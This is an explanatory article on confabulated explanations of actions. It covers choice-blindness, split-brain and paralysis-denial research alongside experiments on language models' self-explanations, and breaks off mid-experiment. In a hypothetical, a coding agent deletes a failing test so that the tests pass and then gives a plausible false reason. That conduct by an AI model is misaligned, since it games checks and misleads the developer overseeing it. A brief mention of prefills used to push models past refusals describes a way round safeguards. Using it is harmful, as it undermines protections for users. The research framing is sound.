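# Confabulated Intentions and Trust in AI Explanations of Actions

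## What is a confabulated intention?

To confabulate is to give an explanation without proper grounds while believing it to be true. A person confabulates an intention when they report having meant to do something, but no such intention lay behind the act. Psychologists and neurologists have studied confabulation in people for decades. Researchers have recently begun running similar experiments on language models, the AI systems that write text and increasingly act on a user's behalf.

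Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected. Some people then gave reasons that could only fit the wrong face. A participant who had picked a blond woman might explain the choice by the dark hair of the woman in the photograph they were handed. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, ran a comparable test on language models. While Gemma-3 27B, an open model from Google, was answering a factual question, Cetoli's software replaced every "the" in its output with "scarf". The model still answered correctly, but it remarked on the odd word and explained it as its own choice, saying "I was trying to be playful."

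Neither the participant nor the model had chosen what they were explaining. Both explanations were fluent, and a listener without the experimenter's record would have little reason to doubt them.

### Confabulation, lying, error and luck

In the clinic, confabulation is a symptom of disorders that damage memory. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a patient modelled on a real case, who correctly reports that he has a wife and four children. He says he has been married for four months, though it has been thirty years. When asked about the children, he explains that they are adopted, which is also false. Henry fills the gap in his memory with something that fits the rest of what he knows, and he believes it.

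In the wider sense, which also covers healthy people without brain damage, a confabulation is a false or ungrounded account that someone gives without intending to deceive and without being aware that it lacks grounds. An account is whatever a person or model says, when asked, about why it acted. This definition excludes lying, because a liar knows that the account is untrue or at least unsupported.

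Distinguishing confabulation from ordinary error takes more care. Bortolotti does so using a 1977 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Most chose the pair furthest to the right, and Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to its position, though others dispute that interpretation. Suppose several people all say they took the right-hand pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia did see it as the brightest and chose it for that reason. She is mistaken about the stockings but not about why she chose them, so hers is an ordinary error. Roberto chose the pair because of its position but doesn't know this, so he is confabulating when he offers brightness as the explanation. Swati also chose because of the position, but she takes "why?" as a request to defend her choice, so she names a feature that would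 make a pair of stockings worth having.

An account can be true and still be a confabulation. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) imagines a hypochondriac who seems to remember, on almost no evidence, having had thyroid cancer, and who did in fact have a thyroid cancer that nobody detected. This confabulation differs from an ordinary lucky guess because a guesser knows he is guessing.

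According to Bernecker, the hypochondriac's seeming memory lacks the right causal link to an earlier state of his that represented the illness. Bernecker prefers this causal definition of confabulated memory to definitions based on evidence, such as Bortolotti's, because a person can have good reason to trust a recollection that has no such link, and can also have a genuine memory without being able to justify it. Philosophers have not settled the dispute. For explanations of actions, though, the causal definition has a practical advantage, because an experimenter can apply it by changing the earlier state and checking whether the explanation changes too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) applies much the same condition to AI and calls it grounding. A model's description of an internal state must causally depend on that state, so that a different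 state would have led to a different description.

One worry about applying the word "confabulation" to models is that Henry believes his story, while it is far from clear that a language model believes anything in that sense. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) uses the cautious phrase "structural analog of confabulation" for a plausible explanation with no connection to the process that produced the behaviour. Applying this phrase requires no view on machine consciousness, but it does require setting aside cases in which a model has the true cause available and writes something else to mislead. Such cases would be nearer to lying, and a transcript alone may not reveal which has happened.

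### What was done, what was intended, and why

An account of an action can be wrong about what the agent did, what the agent intended, or why the action happened. It can easily be right about some of these and not others, though people tend not to separate them in everyday talk. Johansson and colleagues remark that people who reach for a bottle of beer seldom end up with a glass of milk. If someone did, she could be right that she picked up milk and that she meant to pick up beer, and still have no idea why she picked up the milk instead.

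A prior intention is a state that exists before an action, represents what the agent is about to do, and helps cause the action. A description formed afterwards is not a prior intention, and neither is a wish that plays no part in the act. For language models, Lindsey uses "intentions", in quotation marks, in a fairly modest sense to mean a representation, computed beforehand, of the output that the model predicts for itself. Experiments must test whether such a representation also helps cause the output. Johansson and colleagues do not doubt that people can form detailed intentions, but warn against assuming that they do so in everyday decisions. Someone who picks a face after two seconds may have intended to pick that one without having any more detailed intention.

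A reason here means the factor that made the difference to whether the agent acted. Roberto knows which stockings he took and meant to take them, but he is wrong only about the reason. Bortolotti thinks people who confabulate about choices usually know what they chose but lack information about how the choice came about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about human introspection, that people may be able to report information involved in their thinking without access to the processes responsible for it.

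The same split can occur in a model. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted a reason for leaving an expected item out of an answer, then asked the model about the omission. In one sample reply, the model attributes the absence of Coca-Cola to health concerns in its earlier reasoning, where the researchers had planted them. In another, it says Coca-Cola "is not a globally influential brand compared to the others". Both replies correctly acknowledge that Coca-Cola is missing, but only the first gives the cause.

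An account can also be wrong about the action, its cause and the intention behind it. When Qwen2.5-72B, another of the models that Cetoli tested, answered a question about the days of the week, Cetoli's software replaced the word "the" in its answer with "Rowboat". The model then wrote an apology, saying that it had meant to say "That's all!" and that the slip was its own mistake. It was wrong about both the action and the cause, because the software had inserted "Rowboat". It also seems wrong about the intention, because "That's all!" does not contain "the", the word the model had just produced.

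Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that produced the behaviour. A merely plausible explanation sounds reasonable, and *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes telling the two apart as a major goal of research on interpreting language systems. A false explanation can even be more plausible than the true one. Position on a table is a poor reason to prefer a stocking, and Bortolotti observes that the participants' own stories sound more believable than the accurate explanation. Swati's answer raises another difficulty, because "why did you do that?" can ask for a cause or a justification. A good justification may have played no part in the action, so an investigator who wants the cause has to make that clear.

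### What a language model works with

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Cetoli's trick relies on this. Once "scarf" has replaced "the", the model continues from "scarf". The context is all the text the model has to work from at a given moment, including its instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier output. As the model processes each token, it computes a large set of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Activations are the nearest thing a model has to an inner state, and ordinary users never see them.

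Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is text a model produces for itself before it answers or acts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have asked whether such traces can count as self-reports of inner states. However, someone who reads a trace is reading the model's output rather than looking at its activations. A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's turn, as if the model had written it. Lindsey compares it to putting words in the model's mouth, and notes that people commonly use it to push a model into a different character or past a refusal.

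When a user asks a model why it acted, the model runs a new computation over a context that already contains the action. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this later computation uses the representation that drove the decision. The model could construct a plausible explanation from the action alone. But it may still have access to some of what it computed before acting, because in the standard design, a model processing later tokens can draw on intermediate results from earlier ones.

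### Where a true account comes from

Even if an agent's account is true, an investigator may learn nothing from it that she could not have worked out herself. Whether she learns anything more depends on where the account came from.

Privileged access is information about one's own states that an equally informed outside observer does not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to rely on your face, your words or some measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides the idea into the claims that self-knowledge is especially secure and that people sometimes get it by a method only they can use. Most philosophers accept both, though few now hold that people are infallible about all their mental states. Many first-person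 statements don't rely on privileged access at all. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Kate's therapist mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother, and Kate believes it.

An agent can also infer its state from the record of what it did, what it said and what was happening around it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that knowing oneself differs at most in degree from knowing others, and only because people are always present for their own actions. The definition of privileged access needs the words "equally informed" to rule out an advantage that comes only from having seen more of the record. A man may predict his own temper better than a stranger can, for example, but no better than his wife can. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and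 shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She correctly announces that she has a fever, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer and said the same.

Explaining an action from general knowledge of how such agents behave requires even less. Lindsey notes that a model might accurately describe itself as a "transformer-based language model" because its training taught it to, without examining its own architecture. Similarly, an assistant could know that assistants generally book cheaper flights to save users money, and give that as its reason for booking one. The explanation may well be true.

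Song and colleagues tested for the difference using temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of tokens. They had four models write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one. They were also no more accurate about themselves than other models that saw the same instruction and sentence. Temperature is a harsh test because software applies it after the network has finished computing its preferences for the next token, so the activations behind that token need not reflect it. But the same design can be used with fairer targets, to test whether an agent judges itself more accurately than an outsider given the same material.

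Researchers differ on which outsider to compare the model with. Song and colleagues require the model to learn about itself through a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. For Aoki and colleagues, strict privileged access means that the model can reliably recover a fact because its internal states encode it, while an observer with only the model's input and output texts cannot. An engineer who can inspect the network's internals therefore counts as an outsider under Song's definition but not under Aoki's. Lindsey also requires that the internal state influence the model's report from within the model, without passing through what the model has written. A model that concludes from its own strange replies that somebody has jailbroken it (tricked it out of its safety training) has learned something true, but any reader of the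 conversation could have learned it too.

An agent's explanation of its own action has special value as evidence only if the agent has privileged access to its reasons. An agent that reconstructs its reasons from a log may do it well and save someone reading time, but its explanation adds no evidence to what the log already contains. An agent that relies on general knowledge describes the typical case, so it will tend to be wrong when it has behaved atypically, which is often when people ask. An agent might also have privileged access to what it was about to do but none to why. A single explanation could draw on several sources, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises the possibility that human introspection combines several kinds of information.

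### Acting on the answer

People already ask AI systems why they did something and act on the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* lists among the uses of self-explanations debugging, judging whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones, and giving users a justification that they read and trust. These uses all presuppose some causal connection between the computation that produced the action and the one that produced the explanation. Suppose that a coding agent deletes a failing test and tells the developer, when she asks why, that the test was out of date. If that is the reason, she should check her other old tests. If the agent deleted the test because it had been told to make every test pass, she should rewrite the instructions, and the plausible answer has misled her about what to fix. According to Song and colleagues, a model's ability to introspect would also give people a powerful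 tool for assessing its safety, while the lack of that ability would set a basic limit on how far they could trust its reports about itself.

A bad explanation also does harm after the conversation moves to other topics. Because Roberto explained that he chose his stockings for their brightness, he now believes they are brighter than the three identical pairs beside them. Bortolotti counts such further beliefs as a significant drawback of confabulating. The mechanism is more direct in a model, because its explanation stays in the context and becomes input to whatever it writes or does next.

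## What happens when people explain choices they did not make?

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that the choice they are explaining is not the one they made. Johansson and colleagues coined the term in 2005 for the result of their face experiment. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) counts at least 60 studies that have since reproduced the effect. Philosophers and psychologists often cite it as strong evidence that people do not know their own minds. Whether they are right depends on why people miss the swap, which the original experiment could not show.

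### The face experiment

Johansson and colleagues told 120 people that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. Each participant looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For six of the pairs, he asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of those six, he had hidden a card with the other face behind each photograph. In about two seconds, he slid the hidden card over and covered the original with his sleeve, so that the participant picked up the face they had turned down.

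The researchers excluded two people who had seen through a clumsy performance of the trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them, or 13%, as they happened. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone increasingly pointed questions and then described the trick. Anyone who now claimed to have noticed something could pick out the photographs they suspected. Even by this generous count, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose, and those with unlimited time noticed somewhat more. But even with unlimited time and two faces that looked quite different, they noticed at most 27% of the swaps as they happened.

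Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped choices and explanations of real ones. The two sets also matched in length, laughter and how often people could give no reason. Participants did question their motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those explanations. Some people described the face they had really picked rather than the one in their hand. One participant, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said "I chose her because she smiled". The original choice had still shaped that person's explanation, but the person did not notice the mismatch.

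Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked more closely for differences between explanations of real and swapped choices. They collected new explanations from 80 people and compared 228 about real choices with 163 about swapped ones, using more than 30 measures that included hedges, pauses, sentence complexity and word patterns typical of lying. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 material, and neither remains statistically significant after a standard correction for the number of comparisons. The same measures detected more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations, so the lack of a clear difference between real and swapped choices was not simply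 due to insensitive measures.

The comparison shows that a listener cannot pick out the confabulated explanations by how detailed or confident they sound. Johansson and colleagues rightly treat it as only a hypothesis, to be tested in further experiments, that people also make up their explanations of real choices. Failing to find a difference between the two kinds of explanation does not prove that none exists. Also, a person who remembers why she liked a face and a person who is inventing a reason can draw on the same things to say about faces, so their explanations can sound alike.

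Explanations of real choices and of choices people did not make differ more in brain activity than in wording. Vogel scanned 57 people as they silently explained their choices of faces. Explaining an undetected swap produced more activity than explaining a real choice, both in regions that people use to work out what others are thinking and in regions linked to checking memories and to effortful control. Vogel interprets this to mean that both kinds of explanation come from the same process, which has to work harder when a person's memory conflicts with what they have been led to believe.

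### Jam, morals and votes

Choosing between strangers' faces is unusual, and participants had no earlier opinion of them. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) moved the experiment to a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, where 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. While one experimenter talked to the shopper, another screwed the lid back on and turned the jar over. When shoppers went back to sample their favourite and explain why they preferred it, they were tasting or smelling the product they had rejected.

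Shoppers noticed about 14% of these swaps at once. They claimed afterwards to have noticed another 6 or 7%, and in about 12% they remarked that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter than before without realising it was the other product. If all of these count as detection, they detected about a third of the swaps. They detected fewer than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

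*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested opinions that people might be expected to hold more firmly. Participants rated their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale. A trick with the survey form then reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so that someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. Participants then discussed their answers, and 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Many argued coherently for the position they had just rejected. They immediately caught nearly half of the reversals on current political issues and about a third of those on general principles. They were more likely to notice when a strong opinion had been reversed, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when they had marked the extreme end of the scale.

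Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, reported an experiment run during a close Swedish general election. They asked people how they intended to vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They then secretly altered the answers to put each person in the opposite camp and asked them to explain their views. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and the manipulation also shifted how they said they might vote. The effect on voting intentions may not hold in other countries, as *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no such change in Argentina. Other groups have since applied the method to many other kinds of judgement, including, in 2026, the preferences of people who give feedback on AI systems.

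In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues showed that a swap can have lasting effects. A participant might strongly agree that all elementary school students should get free help with homework, and then be told by the experimenter that she had strongly agreed that none should. Participants accepted about half of these false reports. Some only had to acknowledge the false answer, while others had to give reasons for it. Their attitudes moved towards that answer and had not moved back a week later, and the shift was much larger among those who had given reasons. By then, a participant who said she opposed free homework help could have been describing her current opinion correctly, even though she was wrong about her original answer.

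### What makes people notice

In the 2005 experiment, the similarity of the two faces did not affect how often people noticed the swap, but in several later experiments similarity mattered a great deal. In *Haptic choice blindness* (2013), people chose between objects by touch and detected about 22% of swaps between similar objects and 70% between distinctive ones. According to Vogel's literature review, people also notice more swaps when they have a strong preference, feel confident in their decision or know the options well, and fewer when more time passes between the choice and the swap.

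The evidence is less clear on whether people notice more swaps when the choice matters to them. Hall and colleagues promised half of their shoppers the product they chose, expecting them to pay closer attention. The promise made no difference for jam, but for tea, shoppers who expected a gift detected only 20% of the swaps, compared with 46% for the others. Hall and colleagues suspect that shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed more than they had, though they concede that a gift might also make people less willing to complain. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that making the choice more personally relevant did not change how often children and adolescents detected swaps.

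A warning has a much clearer effect. Johansson and colleagues wrote in 2005 that most participants would spot the swaps if they knew to look for them. Vogel tested this with 200 people who chose between faces online. Half were told that the program would sometimes show them the wrong face and were instructed to catch it. The warned participants missed 24% of the swaps, compared with 58% for the unwarned. Unwarned participants were also less likely to notice the first swap if it came late in the session. Vogel suggests that they had learned to trust the screen after a run of accurate trials.

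Careful questioning also helps people detect swaps. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some of the choices they first guided the participant through an interview about the moment of choosing. After these interviews, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The interview might have brought back details that they would otherwise not have used, or it might have strengthened their memory of the choice by making them rehearse it. In either case, participants could recall enough about their original choice to recognize that the photograph was not the one they had chosen.

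### Does missing the swap mean having no access to the intention?

To catch a swap, a participant has to register which face she is choosing and remember it for two seconds. She then has to compare it with the card in her hand, conclude that the card is wrong rather than her memory, and say so. If she misses the swap, at least one of these steps has failed, but we can't tell which from the miss alone. She would have no intention left to consult only if she had never registered the face or had lost all trace of it.

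The results from the warned and interviewed participants suggest that people often miss a swap because they don't compare the photograph with their earlier choice. These participants faced the same kind of choice as everyone else, and most could make the comparison when they had a reason to check or some help. So failing to notice a swap is not enough to show that a person has no access to her earlier choice. The typical participant is better described as someone who could have consulted that choice but didn't, because the photograph in her hand seemed to show what she had chosen. This doesn't explain the quarter of swaps that people missed even when they were looking for them.

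Another possible explanation is that people's preferences are weak. Someone who barely prefers one face to the other has little to notice when they are swapped. The link between strong preferences and detection supports this, and so does a 2021 experiment by Rebouillat and colleagues, who used a brain-computer interface to estimate the internal evidence behind people's decisions. They found confident confabulation mostly where that evidence was weak and variable. But weak preferences cannot explain all the results. According to Vogel, people who face the same pair again without a swap in between tend to repeat their choice, and people with extreme opinions also failed to notice changes in the moral survey. The shoppers also rated the products as easy to tell apart, at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea.

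Poor memory does not explain much of why people miss swaps in choice-blindness studies. In one study that Vogel reviews, people scored 84% on a recognition test after a choice-blindness task. In another, participants who learned afterwards that some trials had involved a swap remembered those trials as accurately as the others. Forgetting presumably plays some part, though, since people miss more swaps after longer delays.

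Some evidence counts against the idea that participants notice the swap but are too polite to say so, a possibility the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised in a commentary published with Johansson and colleagues' 2006 paper. Hall and colleagues told their shoppers about the trick before asking them a final time whether they had noticed it. By then, a wish to please or to avoid looking foolish should have pushed people towards saying yes. In the face experiment, the researchers described a study with secret swaps to the participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them said they would have spotted such a swap. That would be a strange thing to say for someone who had just spotted one and kept quiet. Vogel also reports several studies in which people who cared more about making a good impression were no more prone to choice blindness.

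The idea that people detect the swap unconsciously is harder to dismiss. One eye-tracking study in Vogel's review counts against it, because people's pupils widened when they detected a swap but hardly differed from normal when they did not. Evidence from confidence ratings is conflicting. Hall and colleagues found that shoppers were as confident after an undetected swap as after a real choice. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found that Argentine participants were less confident after undetected swaps, and interpreted this as a sign of unconscious detection. Rebouillat and colleagues found that people were more confident in their mistaken explanations than in their genuine ones. Their brain recordings nonetheless suggested that participants kept tracking the evidence for their original choice but gave it less weight than the false cue in front of them. So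 a trace of the intention may remain active but be outweighed by the false cue, in which case asking people how sure they are would be a poor way to find it.

### Ignorance or a change of mind?

Some philosophers doubt that these experiments show that people lack self-knowledge. The usual reading, which they call choice error, is that a shopper who picked grapefruit jam and now praises the cinnamon-apple is wrong about what she chose and credits herself with a preference she does not have. Their alternative, choice change, is that she believes she chose the cinnamon-apple and comes to prefer it because of that belief. When she gives her reasons, she is describing a real preference that she formed a few seconds earlier. She is right about what she now prefers, but she does not know that her preference has changed or what changed it.

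They have two main arguments. The first is that we normally accept a sincere report of a preference, particularly when the speaker can defend it. People often change their minds without knowing why, so the shopper's different choice a minute ago is a poor reason to tell her that she is mistaken about her own taste. The second is that people later act on the new preference. Participants who have defended a swapped face tend to pick it when they see the same pair again, and the political attitudes in the 2018 study held for at least a week. Proponents do not claim that this covers every case, but they think it fits moral and political opinions especially well.

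Evidence about what people say at the time is less favourable. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that among participants who missed a swap, 20% of responses implied a significant change of preference and 62% stuck to the original one. In the 2018 study, attitudes moved furthest among people who had to give reasons, so giving reasons probably caused some of the change. A participant might therefore start her explanation with the old preference and finish it with the new one.

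Even if choice change is right, it supports the accuracy of participants' explanations less than it seems to. The experimenter asks the participant why she chose a face that she did not choose. Her answer may be a true report of what she likes now, but it cannot be a true account of the earlier act.

Choice blindness also differs from Roberto's confabulation about his stockings, in which he was wrong only about the reason. The person holding the swapped photograph is wrong about which one she chose, and that error leads her to give mistaken reasons.

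### The right face after the wrong movement

If people work out what they chose from the evidence in front of them, it should also be possible to make them disown a choice they did make. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) tested this with 80 people in *The right face at the wrong place*. Participants saw two faces on a screen for three seconds. Pictures of playing-card backs then covered the faces, and participants dragged the cursor to the card hiding the face they preferred. In some trials the program swapped the hidden faces, and participants accepted the wrong face 77% of the time. In others it forced the cursor towards the card they did not want, but revealed the face they had preferred there. In 59% of these trials, participants rejected the face they had preferred and said they preferred the other one.

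They were also very sure of this, with an average confidence of 6.4 out of 7. When the same pair came up again, they were less likely to choose the face they had originally preferred. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people may use a shortcut, reasoning that if the cursor went to the wrong card, the result cannot be their choice, but their data neither confirm this nor rule it out.

Both experiments make sense if the participant's prior intention was fairly unspecific, such as to take "the one on the left." That intention is real and guides her hand, but it conflicts only with the cursor that veers to the right, not with a swapped photograph that arrives from the left. In that case, she might know very well what she was about to do and still be easy to fool about whose face she picked. This would also explain why she needs prompting to recall more, since she would remember details of the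 face without having monitored them.

Moore and Haggard similarly distinguish knowing about an action from knowing the reasons for it. They argue that people generally know about their voluntary actions before they make them, but explain them with the same guesswork that they apply to events in the outside world. They cite a 1991 study in which surgeons electrically stimulated the supplementary motor area, a part of the brain involved in preparing movements. Patients reported an urge to make a particular movement when the current was weak, and made the movement when it was stronger. Since the weak current produced the urge without any movement, the patients cannot have inferred the urge by watching themselves move.

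*Depolarizing American voters*, which gave people in the United States false feedback about their political answers, proposes that participants treat those answers as behaviour and infer the reasons behind them. Choice-blindness experiments cannot establish whether people do the same when nobody has interfered. The experimenter controls which photograph the participant is given, but does not know why she chose the first one. If she explains a real choice by the woman's smile, she may be right, but the experiment cannot test her explanation. To test it, a researcher would have to control what influenced the choice, as Nisbett and Wilson tried to do in their stocking experiment.

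## What do split-brain patients and patients who deny paralysis show?

Researchers can control the cause of a split-brain patient's action by showing an instruction to one half of the brain. They watch the patient carry it out and then ask for an explanation, which has to come from the other half. Patients who deny that they are paralysed make a different mistake, saying they have moved an arm that did not move. Experiments suggest that they did intend to move it.

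### Explaining what the other hemisphere did

A split-brain patient has had surgery that cuts the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons used the operation to relieve severe epilepsy. Patients mostly behave normally afterwards and say they feel unchanged, so researchers need specially designed tests to detect the effects.

The psychologist Michael Gazzaniga began running such tests in the early 1960s. They rely on the fact that each hemisphere receives what a person sees on the opposite side of centre. Each hemisphere also mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. Gazzaniga flashed words and pictures on one side of a screen for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for an eye movement to bring them into the other half of the patient's view. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020)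 recount in *A little history goes a long way* that patients could name what appeared on the right but not what appeared on the left. They could still use their left hand to pick out the object they couldn't name.

In the best-known test, which Gazzaniga ran with Joseph LeDoux, a patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken claw while his right hemisphere received a snow scene. Asked to choose cards that went with the pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had no information about the snow, but he still gave a reason for both choices. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes him as answering, "Oh, that's simple," and explaining that the claw went with the chicken and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop.

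Another of Gazzaniga's tests used written commands. A patient known as PS could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. When the words "stand up" appeared to his right hemisphere, he stood. The experimenter asked why, and he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." LeDoux and colleagues call this "pure confabulation", because the left hemisphere had no information about the command. PS could also answer questions by picking out Scrabble letters with his left hand. He spelled "race car driver" when asked what job he wanted, although he had said "draftsman" aloud.

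PS's explanation is stronger evidence of confabulation than that of the man with the shovel. The man was doing a matching task, and he may have heard "why?" as a request to say how the shovel could fit with the claw. If so, he wasn't claiming to know what had caused his choice, much as Swati defended her choice of stockings without claiming to know its cause. PS's answer is harder to interpret that way, because he claimed that a need had made him stand up.

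### The interpreter hypothesis

Gazzaniga and LeDoux proposed that the left hemisphere has an "interpreter", a process that observes what the person does and constructs an explanation for it. They first explained this with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when events conflict with their expectations. On this account, PS felt discomfort when he noticed his body doing something he had not started, and giving a reason for standing up removed it. In their view, such explanations also help people keep a sense of being a single person, even though many separate brain systems produce their behaviour.

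The interpreter seems to need inference as well as language. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* describes a test in which patients saw pictures of a saucepan and then water. When the left hemisphere received both, the patient could infer boiling water. The coop explanation is an inference of the same kind, because it combines the visible cards with general knowledge about what people do with shovels.

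Many writers extend the hypothesis to everyone. A healthy brain also contains processes that a person cannot describe, so perhaps healthy people also explain their actions by observing them and guessing. The split-brain cases support part of this by showing that a person can give a fluent reason without access to the true cause and without sensing that anything is missing. They are much weaker evidence about how often healthy people get their reasons wrong, because inference can be accurate when it has the relevant facts. If the patient's corpus callosum had been intact, information about the snow scene would have reached his left hemisphere, and the same interpreter could have explained the shovel correctly.

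### How divided is a split brain?

The evidence comes from very few people. Surgeons cut only the corpus callosum in some patients and further connections in others. They now rarely perform the full operation, and in the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), the psychologist Yair Pinto describes the remaining patients as "rapidly decreasing in numbers".

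There is even less evidence about what patients say. LeDoux and colleagues report that PS routinely came up with a story, but they give examples rather than counting how often he did so and how often he admitted that he didn't know. Another patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) say in *Split-Brain* that his comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. That description would fit either a made-up reason or an honest "I don't know".

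More recent experiments have also challenged the idea that the surgery creates two separate minds. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose brain scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. As in the older studies, the patients could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. But they could recognize objects anywhere in view well above chance, and it made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when they were very confident in their answers. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person. *Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of a patient called DDC, found that automatic visual processing seemed divided between the hemispheres, while deliberate processing seemed unified.

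Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres might be cueing each other. For example, one hemisphere could cause a tiny movement of the eyes or face that the other has learned to use as a clue. This would let the patient answer correctly without a single mind being in control. De Haan and colleagues, who include both Pinto and Volz, discuss two further possibilities, that information travels through deeper connections which the surgery leaves intact, and that each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. They agree that the evidence cannot yet settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two.

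PS's answer can be a confabulation whether he has one mind or two, as long as information about the command did not reach the process that produced his explanation. In the newer results, Pinto's patients could sometimes say what was on their left, so whether the information got through needs checking in each case. The number of minds matters more for how we describe the mistake. If there are two, the one that speaks never intended to pick up the shovel. If there is only one, PS may have chosen the shovel because of the snow and then been unable to put that into words.

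### Moving an arm that stays still

Some people who are paralysed on one side of the body (hemiplegia) after a stroke or other brain injury deny that anything is wrong. Neurologists call this denial anosognosia for hemiplegia. It usually follows damage to the right hemisphere, which paralyses the left side. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a description of one patient, CR, who always said that her left arm worked normally. When asked to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds "appeared to be satisfied with her performance". The condition varies. Some patients deny being paralysed but stay in bed, while others admit it and then try to walk.

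Jenkinson and Fotopoulou (2010), in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, explain the mistake using a standard model of how the brain controls movement. When a person intends to move, the brain sends commands to the muscles and uses a copy of them to predict what the movement will feel like. A process called the comparator checks this prediction against feedback from the body. According to the model, people's awareness of moving comes mainly from the prediction. Feedback changes that awareness only when it differs enough from the prediction to produce an error signal. Healthy people regularly correct small errors in their movements without noticing.

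Researchers have disagreed about which part of this system fails. The neurologist Kenneth Heilman suggested that patients no longer form an intention to move the paralysed arm. They therefore predict no movement, so a motionless arm causes no mismatch and they never discover the problem. Chris Frith and colleagues argued that patients do form the intention and predict the movement, but don't register the feedback that contradicts it. Anna Berti and colleagues also think the intention survives, but they place the damage in the comparator. Heilman's account has trouble explaining why some patients feel that they have moved, since on his view they never intended to move.

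The location of the brain damage fits Berti's account fairly well. In *Shared cortical anatomy for motor awareness and motor control*, Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005) found that denial in paralysed patients with right-hemisphere damage was associated with damage to areas involved in planning movements, particularly the premotor cortex. The damage typically spared the supplementary motor area, where weak stimulation gave patients an urge to move in the 1991 study that Moore and Haggard cited. An intention could therefore survive while the system for monitoring the movement failed. But the condition probably involves more than this one system. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) linked it to three brain networks in a study of 174 stroke patients.

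Attempts to detect the intention from muscle activity gave mixed results. In 1994 Heilman's group asked a patient to squeeze with his paralysed hand. His chest muscles did not contract, although they normally tighten when a person tries to squeeze. Berti's group later doubted the diagnosis, because the patient could apparently still squeeze a little. When they asked a different patient with anosognosia to reach with the paralysed arm, a muscle at the back of the neck tensed on that side, as it does when a healthy person reaches.

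### Does the intention produce the false report?

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested the effect of intention directly in four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without it. They used a realistic rubber hand that the patients took for their own left hand. Sometimes the experimenter told the patient to move the hand. At other times the patient expected the experimenter to move it, or expected no movement. The experimenter then asked, "Did your left hand move?"

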